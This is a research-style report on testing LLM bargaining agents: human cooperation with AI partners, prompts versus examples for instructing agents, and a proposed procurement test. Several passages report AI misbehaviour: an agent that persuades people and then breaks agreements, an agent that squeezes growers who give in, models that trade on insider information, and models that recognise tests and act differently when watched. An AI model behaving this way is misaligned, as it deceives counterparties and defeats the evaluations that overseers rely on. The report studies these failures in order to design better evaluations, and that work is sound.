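When people couldn't tell whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding, the index was 0.71, no lower than for a known human, although they expected others to delegate. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that transparency about AI can reduce welfare. But part of the effect may come from the design, because people in the open condition made two choices side by side, which encourages them to treat the two partners differently, while people in the hidden condition made only one. Adding a group that makes a single choice for a partner they know to be ChatGPT would show how much this matters.

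### Why the results differ

The table compares the main features of the three experiments.

| | Wang and colleagues | Anwar and Georgalos | Dvorak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Before every round | None, once per game or every round | None |
| Rounds with one partner | One | Five on average | One decision per game |
| Someone receives the AI's winnings | None described | None described | Yes |
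| Human comparison | Separate group | Separate group, only with chat | Same people choose for both |
| Penalty for a known AI | Yes, except for the fair agent | None found with chat | Yes |

Chat is the most obvious candidate. Without it, people have to guess how an AI will play, and the results of the coordination game suggest they find this difficult. Anwar and Georgalos also cite an experiment by Paweł Niszczota and colleagues in which communication increased cooperation with LLMs in one-shot games, so its benefits aren't limited to repeated play.

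But chat can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the Wang experiment talked to all three agents and still cooperated less with two of them. How the agent responds to defection probably matters too. GPT-5.2 usually cooperated until its partner defected and then punished, which is closer to reciprocity than to the cooperative agent's unconditional kindness. Without chat, its punishments lasted 2.4 rounds on average.

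A study of groups fits this explanation. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues had nearly 2,000 people play a repeated public goods game with partners they assumed to be machines. Letting players either reward or punish each other increased cooperation, but the machine penalty disappeared only when they could do both.

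Who receives the money probably doesn't explain the difference. People should be more willing to cooperate when a real person benefits, but Dvorak and colleagues found a penalty in that situation. Statistical precision might explain some of the difference, because a loss as small as the one they found in the prisoner's dilemma would be hard to detect with 54 people per group.

Researchers still need to run an experiment that varies the partner, the chat and the number of rounds independently, with the same payoffs and the same model throughout. Until then, an evaluator shouldn't assume that a result from an agent that talks with people over many rounds also applies to a silent agent that people meet once.

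### Paying to punish an unfair algorithm

People can also respond to an agent by punishing it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam (2026) studied whether people do this and whether it satisfies them. Dolan (2026) reports in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* that the experiments had more than 6,000 participants. People gave up their own money to punish unfair algorithms as often as unfair people, and they were about equally angry at both.

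This doesn't contradict the machine penalty, because people can be less generous towards a machine and still demand the same fairness from it. Dvorak and colleagues similarly found that when chance decided whether ChatGPT took over, people offered it less in the ultimatum game, but an index combining the lowest offer they would accept with how much they returned in the trust game did not change significantly. In the repeated game by Borthakur and colleagues mentioned earlier, people rejected low offers from an AI more often. None of these results suggests that people are more lenient towards an unfair agent because it's a machine.

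Punishing a machine may be less satisfying, though. In one of Eng and Yam's studies, people felt less strongly that justice had been done after punishing a machine than after punishing a person. Later studies replicated only some of these findings. If people punish machines just as often but get less satisfaction from it, satisfaction can't be their only motive. They may hope to change the machine's behaviour, or they may simply be unwilling to accept an unfair outcome.

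If B rejects an unfair offer from A's agent, A loses the money, and B's motive for rejecting it makes little difference to A. A live test should therefore let B reject offers.

Dolan reports that people felt more strongly that justice was done when the machine reacted by sounding hurt or promising fairer offers. A true promise gives B useful information about the next offer. An agent that sounds hurt may leave B more satisfied without giving B that information.

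### Could a manipulative agent pass?

Under the third meaning of psychological alignment, an agent succeeds if people cooperate with it in return. But a manipulative agent could also get people to cooperate, for example by flattering them or inventing a sad story about its principal.

The objection partly applies to the experiments above. In the Wang experiment, the researchers instructed the agents to work out the best pair of strategies for themselves and their partner, then write persuasive messages to influence the partner's choice. The fair agent got people to agree more often than human partners did, and then broke some of the agreements. The researchers weren't trying to build a manipulative agent, but a high cooperation rate doesn't show whether an agent persuades people honestly.

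It can also reward an agent for leaving its partners worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma from the beginning of this report, players get 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5. Suppose the curve for broken promises did show cause and effect. People would then cooperate half the time with an agent that always cooperates, and 56% of the time with one that defects at random in 18% of rounds.

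| | People cooperate | Person's average points | Agent's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 50% | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| Defects in 18% of rounds | 56% | 3.26 | 1.96 |

Partners cooperate more with the second agent, but they lose 0.74 points per round and the agent gains only 0.46. An evaluator who looked only at the first column would choose this agent, even though most of its partners would want to avoid it.

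But getting cooperation by manipulation is harder than this objection suggests, at least when people can see the results. The selfish agent in the Wang experiment also reached agreements often, but it kept breaking them, and people cooperated with it least of all. The criterion is therefore most vulnerable in one-shot dealings, where people learn too late that a promise was false, and with agents that cheat too rarely to be noticed.

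An agent isn't always at fault when people rarely cooperate with it. Participants exploited the cooperative agent even though it kept its promises, which would give its principal, but not its partners, reason to complain. If people refuse to cooperate with an agent because they distrust all machines, better behaviour may not help.

Cooperation is still worth measuring, because without it an agent can't get much done for its principal. But an evaluator should report it together with both sides' earnings and the share of promises the agent kept. The contractualist standard discussed earlier also rules out terms that people accept only because of deception. To check for this, the evaluator could show participants the agent's instructions and its record with other people after they finish the first set of games, then let them play again for money. If cooperation stays about the same, it didn't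 depend on withholding that information. A sharp fall would suggest that it did, although some participants might use the information to exploit an agent that was honest with them.

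## What people say they want from agents and what their choices show

An evaluator can ask people what they expect of an agent, as in the norm ratings described earlier, or watch how they choose and treat agents. The two methods can give different answers. Models often state one ranking of values but choose by another, and people aren't always consistent either. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022) describes an experiment in which over 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a human for deciding how to redistribute money, yet they rated the humans' decisions more favourably. A designer's choice between an algorithm and a person would depend on which of these results they followed.

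### Choosing whether to play again

*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) compared what people said about game-playing agents with whether they wanted to meet the agents again. The agents learned a game called Coins by trial and error, playing against copies of themselves, and were not language models.

In Coins, two players move around a small room where coins appear in two colours, one for each player. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. In the short run, a player always scores more by taking every coin they can. If both players do this, about half the coins they take are the other player's colour, so their combined score is around zero.

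The researchers trained two kinds of agent, one to maximise its own points and one to give equal weight to both players' points. They also made a clumsy version of each, in which random moves replaced half of the agent's choices. They then ran three studies with 501 participants in the US, who earned money for their points:

- In the first study, 101 people played 12 one-minute rounds, three with each agent. After every round they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent seemed. After every second round they said which of the last two agents they preferred.
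- The second study repeated this with 99 people and added 2 points to every payoff, so that nobody could lose points.
- In the third, 301 people played one round with a single agent and rated it. They then chose whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone.

The first two studies measured stated preferences, and the third measured revealed preferences. The researchers combined the first two ratings into a warmth score and the last two into a competence score. An odds ratio of 2 in the table means that one extra point on the rating scale doubles the odds of preferring the agent. R² measures how well each kind of information explains the preferences, and can be compared only within a column.

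| | Stated, original payoffs | Stated, raised payoffs | Choice to play again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio for warmth | 2.23 | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| Odds ratio for competence | 0.78 | 0.81 | No clear effect |
| R² using the participant's score | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| R² using warmth and competence | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

How warm an agent seemed mattered about as much for people's choices as for what they said. If someone had a 50% chance of playing again, that chance would rise to about 68% if the agent seemed one point warmer. McKee and colleagues conclude that what people say about agents isn't entirely "cheap talk", meaning statements that have no consequences for the speaker.

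This agreement is between groups, because no participant both stated a preference between agents and chose whether to play again. The studies therefore can't show how many people would say one thing and do another. Participants in the third study had also just rated their partner when they chose, and some may have felt they should act consistently with their rating.

It's hard to tell from the table whether people care more about an agent's intentions than about money. The screen showed only the last three coins collected and no running score, so participants may have judged how much an agent was costing them by whether it kept taking their coins, which would also make it seem cold. However, warmth still predicted choices when the researchers accounted for the score.

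The competence result surprised the researchers, who don't explain it. One likely reason is that a slow partner leaves more coins for the participant to take. Between the two selfish agents, people preferred the clumsy one, which presumably did them less damage. Few people would want a clumsy agent to negotiate *for* them, so this preference probably wouldn't extend to agents that represent them.

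A choice to play again also doesn't show how someone will treat the agent. A person may return to a generous partner because they like it or because it is easy to take coins from. Some participants felt guilty about taking coins from the generous agents, and one wrote, "I stole some of their coins because it was easy." In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, students cooperated less with an agent that always cooperated than with a fair one.

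### Instructing an agent by words or by examples

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, studied people as principals rather than partners. They asked whether an agent serves someone better if it reads that person's instructions or sees examples of their choices. The experiment had four steps:

1. Participants chose between two lotteries, 13 times.
2. They wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They had to spend at least a minute on it and could look back at their choices.
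3. They decided whether an agent should receive their choices or their prompt.
4. They made 13 more choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the agents' predictions.

The bonus came from one randomly picked lottery. Three times out of four, an agent had chosen that lottery, so participants had a reason to write a good prompt. The researchers analysed 267 of the 296 US adults who finished, excluding 23 who had pasted text into their prompt and six whose prompts were useless.

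The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Ellis and Huang measured each agent's accuracy by its match rate, the share of the 13 later choices it predicted correctly. Random guessing would give 50%.

| What the agent received | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two choices from easy questions | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
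| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two choices were enough to do as well as the prompt if they came from the harder questions or from questions designed to reveal common inconsistencies. Easy questions are less useful because nearly everyone answers them the same way.

Agents predicted only slightly better from choices than from prompts, by 3 percentage points. With no information about the person, they were right 65% of the time. Prompts added 6 points to that and choices added 9, so the advantage looks larger when compared with these gains. Results also varied widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, prompts for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

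The problem seems to be how people write their prompts. Prompts that Claude wrote using only the same 13 choices did significantly better than people's own, though they were also more than six times as long. Choices had the largest advantage for people whose preferences are hard to summarise. For example, someone may prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every chance divided by four, so under standard theory the preference shouldn't flip. Participants with no such reversals did about equally well with either method. For those with the maximum of four, the estimated gap was about 7 points.

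The task concerned only risk, and nobody else's money depended on the choices, so participants had no norm of fairness to follow and little reason to make themselves look good. Ellis and Huang suggest social desirability as a case for future research. In a task about fairness, the gap could be wider, because people can give an answer that flatters them. It could also be narrower, because "split it evenly" is much easier to write than a description of one's attitude to risk.

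The match rate also treats people's later choices as the correct answer, so if someone writes "don't gamble" and then gambles, an agent that gambles scores higher than one that doesn't. That makes sense for predicting what people will do, but it can't show whether their choices or their words better represent what they want.

### The case for trusting choices

People lose nothing by saying they would share money. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises a 1994 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues in which students at the University of Iowa played the dictator game for $5. Those who played for real money offered less than those who played without pay. An agent that based its offers on the hypothetical games would give away more real money than the person it acts for would. Norm ratings don't solve this problem because they don't measure how much money people would give up to follow the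 norms.

People also leave preferences out of their instructions, even when they're sincere. In an example from Ellis and Huang, a traveller asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with a very long layover. Past bookings might have shown that the traveller avoids such layovers. Similarly, someone might tell a bargaining agent to "get a fair price" without mentioning that they always give way to elderly sellers and never to dealers.

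Relying on instructions can also create a new inequality. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person, and partly depended on who had written the instructions. They call the ability to make an agent pursue one's own aims "machine fluency". Two people with the same idea of fairness could get agents that behave quite differently because one writes better prompts.

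### The case for trusting statements

People don't always endorse what they do, because they may be in a hurry or tempted by money in front of them. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, a 2019 study led by Celso de Melo, found that people programmed self-driving vehicles to cooperate more than they would have cooperated as drivers. The experiments had 1,225 participants (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019). According to the study, people cooperate more when programming because selfish short-term rewards stand out less to them. A vehicle that learned from the same people's driving would have learned to cooperate less.

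Choices also depend on beliefs that people may adopt because they are convenient. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) had 899 people in the US each choose 30 times between a selfish division of money and one that was better for the other player. They varied who the other player was and what happened to its earnings.

| Other player | Unselfish choices |
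|---|---|
| A person | 30% |
| A machine whose earnings go to another participant | 24% |
| A machine whose earnings go to its programmer | 24% |
| A machine, with no information about its earnings | 14% |
| A machine that keeps its earnings | 13% |
| A machine whose earnings nobody receives | 9% |

Without information, people were about as selfish as when the machine kept the money. Asked afterwards where they thought it went, 42% of them said that nobody got it. Only 18% of a separate group, who had read the same instructions but had no money at stake, gave that answer. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that players believed what let them keep more with a clear conscience. (Different assistants classified the two groups' answers, which might account for some of the difference.)

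This makes past experiments poor evidence of what people expect. In 132 of the 160 earlier studies that von Schenk and colleagues reviewed, participants received no information about the machine's earnings. An agent that learned from such data might conclude that people see no need to share with machines, then apply that conclusion to an agent whose earnings go to B.

An agent that copied how people treat a partner who always cooperates would learn to take advantage of generosity, but those same people might be appalled if an agent did this to them. When people say how agents should behave, they might at least apply the same rule to both sides.

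What people say can still be self-serving. In the redistribution experiment, people's ratings depended mainly on their own material interests and their ideals of fairness. A person who gains from an unequal split may honestly call it fair. But an evaluator can ask people before they know which side they'll be on, whereas people making choices in real deals are always on one side.

### How fair should a bargaining agent be?

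Suppose someone wants an agent to make and answer offers for them in ultimatum games. They say £10 should be split evenly, but they have offered £3.50 on average when bargaining in person. Should the agent offer £5 or £3.50?

People behave differently when they act through an agent, so the choice isn't simply between what a person says and what they do. de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, tested this in four online experiments in the US. In the first, 197 people divided 20 lottery tickets with another player, either in person or by programming an agent. Programming the agent involved little more than setting the offer beforehand. On average, people offered 7.22 tickets through an agent and 6.39 in person. They also offered less when an agent represented the *other* player (6.34 tickets) than when that player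 took part directly (7.27).

Both differences are modest, and the first only just passed the usual significance threshold (p = .043). An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (2016), reports nearly the same figures from 194 people. The two samples are so similar that both papers probably describe the same experiment, so the earlier one shouldn't count as a replication.

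The evidence from refusals is stronger. In the second experiment, people who were offered 2 or 3 tickets out of 20 accepted 62% of the time in person, but only 39% through an agent. The third experiment added a group who decided in advance which offers to accept, without an agent. They accepted 46% of the time, almost the same as the 45% for people using an agent, while people deciding on the spot accepted 60%. So the agent itself may matter less than having to settle on a rule before seeing the offer.

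Delegation doesn't always make people fairer, though. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that several studies found more selfishness or cheating. One possible reason is that people who would never write an instruction like "offer £1" might still choose the agent with the best record of keeping money. In an experiment by John Hamman and colleagues, described in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, principals picked someone to give money away for them instead of writing a rule, and they tended to pick whoever gave least.

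Learning from examples has these complications too. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found that people play the ultimatum game differently when they believe an AI will learn from them. WashU, the researchers' university, reports that participants sought fair splits more often, even at a cost to themselves, and continued to do so after the training ended. If A knows the agent is learning, A's examples may show how A wants the agent to behave rather than how A normally behaves.

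The best guide is therefore an instruction that A gives in advance for specific deals, knowing what it will cost, rather than A's general opinion or past offers. Deciding in advance avoids much of the temptation of the moment, and A has a reason to be sincere because real money depends on the instruction. Past choices are still useful for drafting it, since the agent could point out that A has usually offered £3.50 despite favouring an even split, and ask which to use. This approach also avoids relying on A to know which source of information is better. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, only 56% of the participants for whom the choice made a difference picked the more accurate agent, which isn't significantly better than chance.

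If A doesn't answer, the agent's behaviour may depend on who built it. When the prompt and the choices implied different decisions, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. For offers, following the statement seems the better default, because A can see what an overly generous agent costs and correct it, whereas B bears the cost of an overly stingy one and can't change A's instructions.

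Refusals need more caution, because refusing an unfair offer loses A the deal. In de Melo and colleagues' fourth experiment, 96 people sold mobile phones to a very tough buyer, whose best offer was worth 140 points out of a possible 760. Sellers who dealt with the buyer directly reached an agreement 44% of the time, compared with 23% for sellers who had taught an agent by example. Sellers who reached no agreement earned nothing. Some may have been glad to turn such a buyer down, but an agent should check with its principal before refusing a deal because it is unfair.

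Many people would welcome being asked by their agent. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites a study of more than 200 people, who preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, although they got better results when an agent negotiated for them. But *Choose Your Agent* (2026) notes that users may prefer a worse agent if it demands less thought, so an agent that asks about every offer would probably annoy them.

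Agency law, the body of law on people who act for others, also gives a reason to put A's actual instruction first. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests negotiating agents against duties from this law, including loyalty and staying within the authority the principal has actually given. An agent that hands B £5 when A has authorised £3.50 breaks the second duty, even if the split is fair.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes a tension between loyalty to the principal, A, and helpfulness to the person on the other side, B. A's preferences, stated or revealed, cover only loyalty. To determine what B is entitled to expect, an evaluator still needs norm ratings like those that Niszczota and Antoniou collected.

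## Building a test and knowing when its result misleads

A company that wants to release a bargaining agent must use the results from norm ratings, games and human partners to decide whether the agent may deal with people. An evaluator can follow a fixed procedure to make that decision, but it is harder to know when an agent that passes would still treat people badly in use.

### Screening agents before release

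Chen and colleagues propose testing agents in controlled games and simulated markets before they make decisions with real consequences. The evaluator varies the agent's role, its options, the payoffs and what it can expect of the other players. The evaluator then estimates a utility function from the agent's choices and checks whether those choices stay the same when only the description of the game changes. The choice of game depends on the agent's job. For example, a trust game can show whether an agent that manages other people's money still returns it when keeping it becomes more tempting, and a repeated pricing game can show whether competing agents drift towards monopoly prices.

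An accredited outside evaluator would run the tests through controlled access to the model, so the developer wouldn't have to publish its code or training data. The certificate would cover one model version with a particular system prompt, set of tools, field of use and authority to decide. Chen and colleagues call this combination a deployment envelope. The certificate would lapse if any part of the envelope changed, which is sensible given how much cooperation varies between generations of the same company's models.

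Chen and colleagues set no pass mark, so it is less clear what would count as failing. They suggest that regulators could set up a board to choose a standard for each field, such as competitive prices for agents that set consumer prices, or equal treatment of applicants for agents that allocate benefits. An evaluator can describe an agent but can't fail it until somebody turns such a standard into a number.

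The number matters because passing would have legal effects. In the milder version of the proposal, a court would presume that a developer who had passed the tests and made the required disclosures was not negligent if the agent later caused harm. The injured person could try to prove otherwise, but would have a weaker claim even if the agent should have failed the test. In the stronger version, developers of high-impact systems would need insurance, and insurers would have a financial reason to demand tests that work.

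Chen and colleagues say that a behavioural profile is useful only if it predicts behaviour outside the games. Their evidence is the version of GPT-4o that Lu and colleagues trained on Kantian examples. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, rose from 0.22 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy on part of a social-bias test rose from 0.72 to 0.97. The training therefore changed behaviour outside the games, but the profile didn't predict these changes, because nothing about jailbreaks follows from a Kantian weight of 0.5. A prediction about prices did follow from the utility function, but the Kantian agents did the opposite, as described earlier.

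### A test for an agent that buys from people

Companies already use agents to negotiate supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Suppose a hotel chain wants an agent to buy vegetables from small farms. A load is worth £100 to the hotel and costs the grower £60 to produce, so a deal creates a £40 gain, which a price of £80 splits evenly. If the two sides don't agree, neither gets anything. The numbers in this example are illustrative unless attributed to a source.

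The evaluator first elicits expectations with the Krupka–Weber method. The raters are 150 growers and 150 people who buy for catering firms, in separate sessions so that neither group's norm hides the other's. They rate each price separately for an AI buyer and a human buyer. They also rate conduct, such as inventing a rival offer or going back on an agreed price. Suppose both groups give an AI buyer 0.70 for paying £80 and −0.45 for paying £65.

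Next, the agent negotiates with four scripted growers. One holds out for an even split, one matches the agent's concessions, one bargains hard and sometimes walks away, and one gives in to any pressure. The evaluator runs each grower with five sets of payoffs, five wordings and two orders of presenting the facts, and repeats each combination ten times, which makes 4 × 5 × 5 × 2 × 10 = 2,000 negotiations. The evaluator then converts all prices to their equivalents in the £60–£100 case so they can be compared.

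The evaluator should keep every offer as well as the final price, because similar totals can result from different bargaining behavior. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a bargaining study in which groups of people and groups of LLM agents created about the same total gain. The agents made cautious proposals that the others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often.

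The evaluator uses separate conversations to ask the agent what price it ought to pay, because asking during a negotiation could influence the next offer. The agent can answer "it depends."

Next, 300 people play the grower for real money. Half negotiate with the agent and half with a human buyer, and they know which. The hotel's share also goes to a real person. *PieArena* (2026) is a useful model for this stage. In one of its studies, students acted as sellers and an agent as the buyer, and 92.1% of the 89 completed sessions ended in a deal. Both sides had to confirm structured contract terms, which avoids arguments about whether a friendly message counted as acceptance.

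The evaluator publishes the pass marks before the test begins, because it would otherwise be easy to find a measure afterwards on which the agent does well. The last column shows results for an invented agent that pays £80 each to three of the scripted growers and £65 to the one who gives in.

| Measure | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of prices paid | At least 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Average rating with each scripted grower | At least 0 with every one | **−0.45 with the one who gives in** |
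| Difference in average price between any two wordings | At most £2 | £1.20 |
| Invented offers and broken agreements | None in 2,000 negotiations | None |
| Price it says it should pay, minus average price paid | At most £5 | £3.75 |
| Share of human growers who reach a deal, compared with human buyers | At most 10 points lower, with 95% confidence | 88% against 90%, so at most 8 points lower |
| Hotel's share of the gain | At least 40% | 59% |

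The agent fails because of the second row, which shows that it takes seven-eighths of the gain when a grower doesn't resist. Its behavior looks decent on average, so the hotel would have released it without that row.

An evaluator who cared only about the principal might not object. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) argues that the central question in delegated bargaining is whether agents advance their principals' economic interests, not whether they bargain like people. It compares agents with fully rational bargainers who have private information, which helps to separate deals that create value from those that only move it between the two sides. In the example, paying £65 instead of £80 moves £15 from the grower to the hotel, while a failed negotiation destroys £40 of value. This comparison is a good way to check the last row of the table, but it can't replace the checks for the first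 two rows.

Finding no broken agreements in 2,000 negotiations doesn't show that the agent never breaks one. If the negotiations are independent, the true rate could still be about 3 in 2,000, which would mean 15 broken agreements in 10,000 real deals. The agent also has to pass all seven marks. If a good agent has a 95% chance of passing each one, and the results are independent, it passes all seven only 70% of the time. The evaluator can allow one repeat of a failed part with new data, as long as the rules provide for it from the start.

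### Wording and order

Small changes in wording can reverse a model's decisions. The forum post *minor wording changes produce major shifts in ai behavior* describes nine changes to the wording and format of an insider-trading scenario. Two of the four models that engaged in insider trading reacted significantly to all nine changes. Llama 3.3 70B's rate of insider trading varied by 88.7%, so its decision depended almost entirely on surface details.

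The procedure for obtaining an answer can also affect the answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compared structured procedures that differed in details such as whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation. The procedures led to the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order of a user's reasons affects a model's advice. They ran 48,000 simulated conversations with four frontier models. A simulated user described a dilemma, such as whether to buy cheap, sweatshop-made supplies for a charity event, gave one reason for and one against, then asked what to do. When the order of the reasons was reversed, the models switched between recommending the action and advising against it in 13–22% of cases, depending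 on the model.

The order of the reasons changed the average judgement significantly only when they came in separate messages, and the later reason then counted for more. Tennant and colleagues ran each version once, so some of the switches may be ordinary variation between runs, but chance wouldn't consistently favour the later reason. Order may also be informative in a conversation, because a user who objects after hearing the model's first reaction might be hinting at what they want. When the user stated a preferred answer, three of the four models moved towards it, by 2% to 6.5% of the scale on average. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't move significantly.

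These were requests for advice, but arguments in a negotiation also come one message at a time, so an evaluator who puts all the facts into one prompt could miss the effect. In the hotel test, half of the growers should mention their poor harvest before the agent mentions a cheaper rival, and half afterwards. Some growers should also say what they think is fair.

Reversing the answer scale can show whether an odd result is an artefact. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash approved of sacrificing someone in several dilemmas where other models strongly disapproved. When the researchers flipped the scale so that low numbers meant "acceptable", the model switched from high numbers to low ones. It also argued for the same view in its own words. So the model did hold an unusual position, at least in those dilemmas, and wasn't just picking high numbers.

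Varying the wording and averaging the results removes this problem from the measurement, but the problem remains in the agent because each grower encounters only one wording and one order. The pass rule therefore has a separate mark for differences between wordings.

### Games the model already knows

Textbooks, papers and websites have discussed the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game for decades, so a model has read many descriptions of how to play them. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that this makes such games a poor guide to how models compare with people. In Teo's account,

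human choice = standard solution + δ

where δ (delta) is the systematic way in which people depart from what a fully rational player would do. A model that has seen the standard solution can retrieve it without the mental limits that produce δ, so its own δ should be close to zero in familiar games.

The evidence Teo collects doesn't fit this well. In one study, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. The standard solution is never to cooperate, so the model was further from it than people were. Models may well repeat their training data, but that data also includes the ideas that fair players split evenly and that cooperation is admirable.

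Teo's four checks are still worth considering. They test whether departures from the standard solution have the structure found in people:

| Check | What the evaluator does | Sign of a human-like pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on conditions | Tests whether δ changes with the stakes, the framing or how identifiable the opponent is | A significant relationship (p < .05) |
| Asymmetry | Measures whether δ leans to one side, as a theory such as loss aversion predicts | Skewness above 0.5 in that direction |
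| Repetition | Tests whether a choice depends on the player's previous choice, given the state of the game | It does in people; Teo predicts it won't in models |
| Paraphrase | Presents the game in at least five wordings with the same meaning | Coefficient of variation below 0.2 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the dictator game the standard solution is to give nothing, so δ is the gift. Gifts of £5, £4.50, £5, £4 and £5.50 under five wordings have a coefficient of 0.12 and pass. Mistral Small 3.1, which offered 44% in the third person and 16% in the first, would score 0.66 on those two wordings. But the measure is too strict for small gifts. An agent that gives 10p under one wording and 20p under another scores 0.47, although the difference is trivial. A limit in pounds, as in the hotel test, avoids this problem.

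The repetition check can also fail an agent that is a good partner. An agent that plays tit-for-tat responds only to its partner's last move. Once the evaluator accounts for that move, the agent's own previous choice doesn't help predict its next one, so the agent doesn't look human. For psychological alignment, responding to the partner matters more than having human habits.

An agent can easily pass the paraphrase check, like other consistency tests, by giving the same answer every time. So the evaluator also needs a version of the game in which the familiar answer no longer fits. Suppose the grower also receives a £10 subsidy for each load sold. The total gain rises to £50, and an even split requires a price of £75. An agent that works from the payoffs would notice this, while one that just takes the midpoint between £60 and £100 would still offer £80. Raters would have to judge this version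 too, since people might still think £80 is fair.

Teo suggests using new games as well, after checking that their payoffs and names don't appear in major public training datasets. Developers rarely publish all the data a model was trained on, so this check can't prove that a game is new. Chen and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, in which the evaluator draws payoffs, framings and settings at random from a very large set and keeps the draw secret until the test. Memorised answers then help little, provided the draws include cases where the usual answer is wrong.

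### Agents that ignore their partner

An agent can give sensible answers about a game and still play it rigidly. Another paper by Teo, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. "Level-k" refers to how many steps ahead a player reasons. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on.

In a public goods game with 20 tokens per round, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens. Even when told that it was the last round, the largest model almost always contributed its usual amount.

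Yet the same model seemed to respond to others when the researchers simply told it the others' average contribution. For each extra token in that average, it gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 typical of people who cooperate if others do. The study concludes that models pick a level of play for each type of game and don't update it as the game goes on.

The flat contributions may have another cause. The models played in groups with other agents running on the same model, and a player who matches others has no reason to cut back if nobody else does. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator needs scripted partners who start generously and then stop contributing. Model size may also matter, since the largest Qwen model tested has only 32 billion parameters and Affonso found that several larger models do defect in the last round.

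Models can be rigid in either direction. According to *SODE* (2026), which tests agents in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, models trained to follow instructions can stay too cooperative with partners who exploit them, while reasoning models may give up cooperation for a short-term gain. Averaging results over many partners could make both kinds of model look normal.

Chen and colleagues suggest that playing fair in the same way whatever the payoffs could also be a sign that a developer has trained an agent to look good in famous games. That seems too suspicious as a general rule. If people think an even split is right whether the gain is £40 or £400, an agent that always splits evenly is doing what they expect. The evaluator should instead vary something that changes what people think is fair. If raters think a grower who delivers at night deserves £85, an agent that still pays £80 isn't adjusting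 to the change.

Evaluators can therefore remove most of this threat by using scripted partners with different strategies, including some who change strategy halfway through. The only extra work is reporting the results for each partner separately.

### Models that recognise a test

A better design helps less if the agent can tell that it's in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, which is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

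Li and colleagues asked models directly whether they were being tested, so their scores show whether models can recognise a test, not how often they think about it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports some evidence on how often they do. In one case, researchers found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations.

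It is harder to say how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that alter the model's internal activity. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested made it more likely to misbehave in some cases. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites similar experiments in which the size and even the direction of the effect varied between models.

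Other results suggest that suspecting a test has only a small effect on behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, reports mixed evidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. But suspicion may have been more common in episodes with obvious hazards, and the researchers found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model worked out that it was in a simulation, guessed that the evaluators wanted it to pour a liquid, and did so, although it had also considered that it might be right to refuse.

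In a bargaining test, an agent that recognises it is being tested might pay growers more to look good, or less because it thinks the aim is to win. This uncertainty is worse than a known bias, because an evaluator who doesn't know the direction of the bias can't correct for it.

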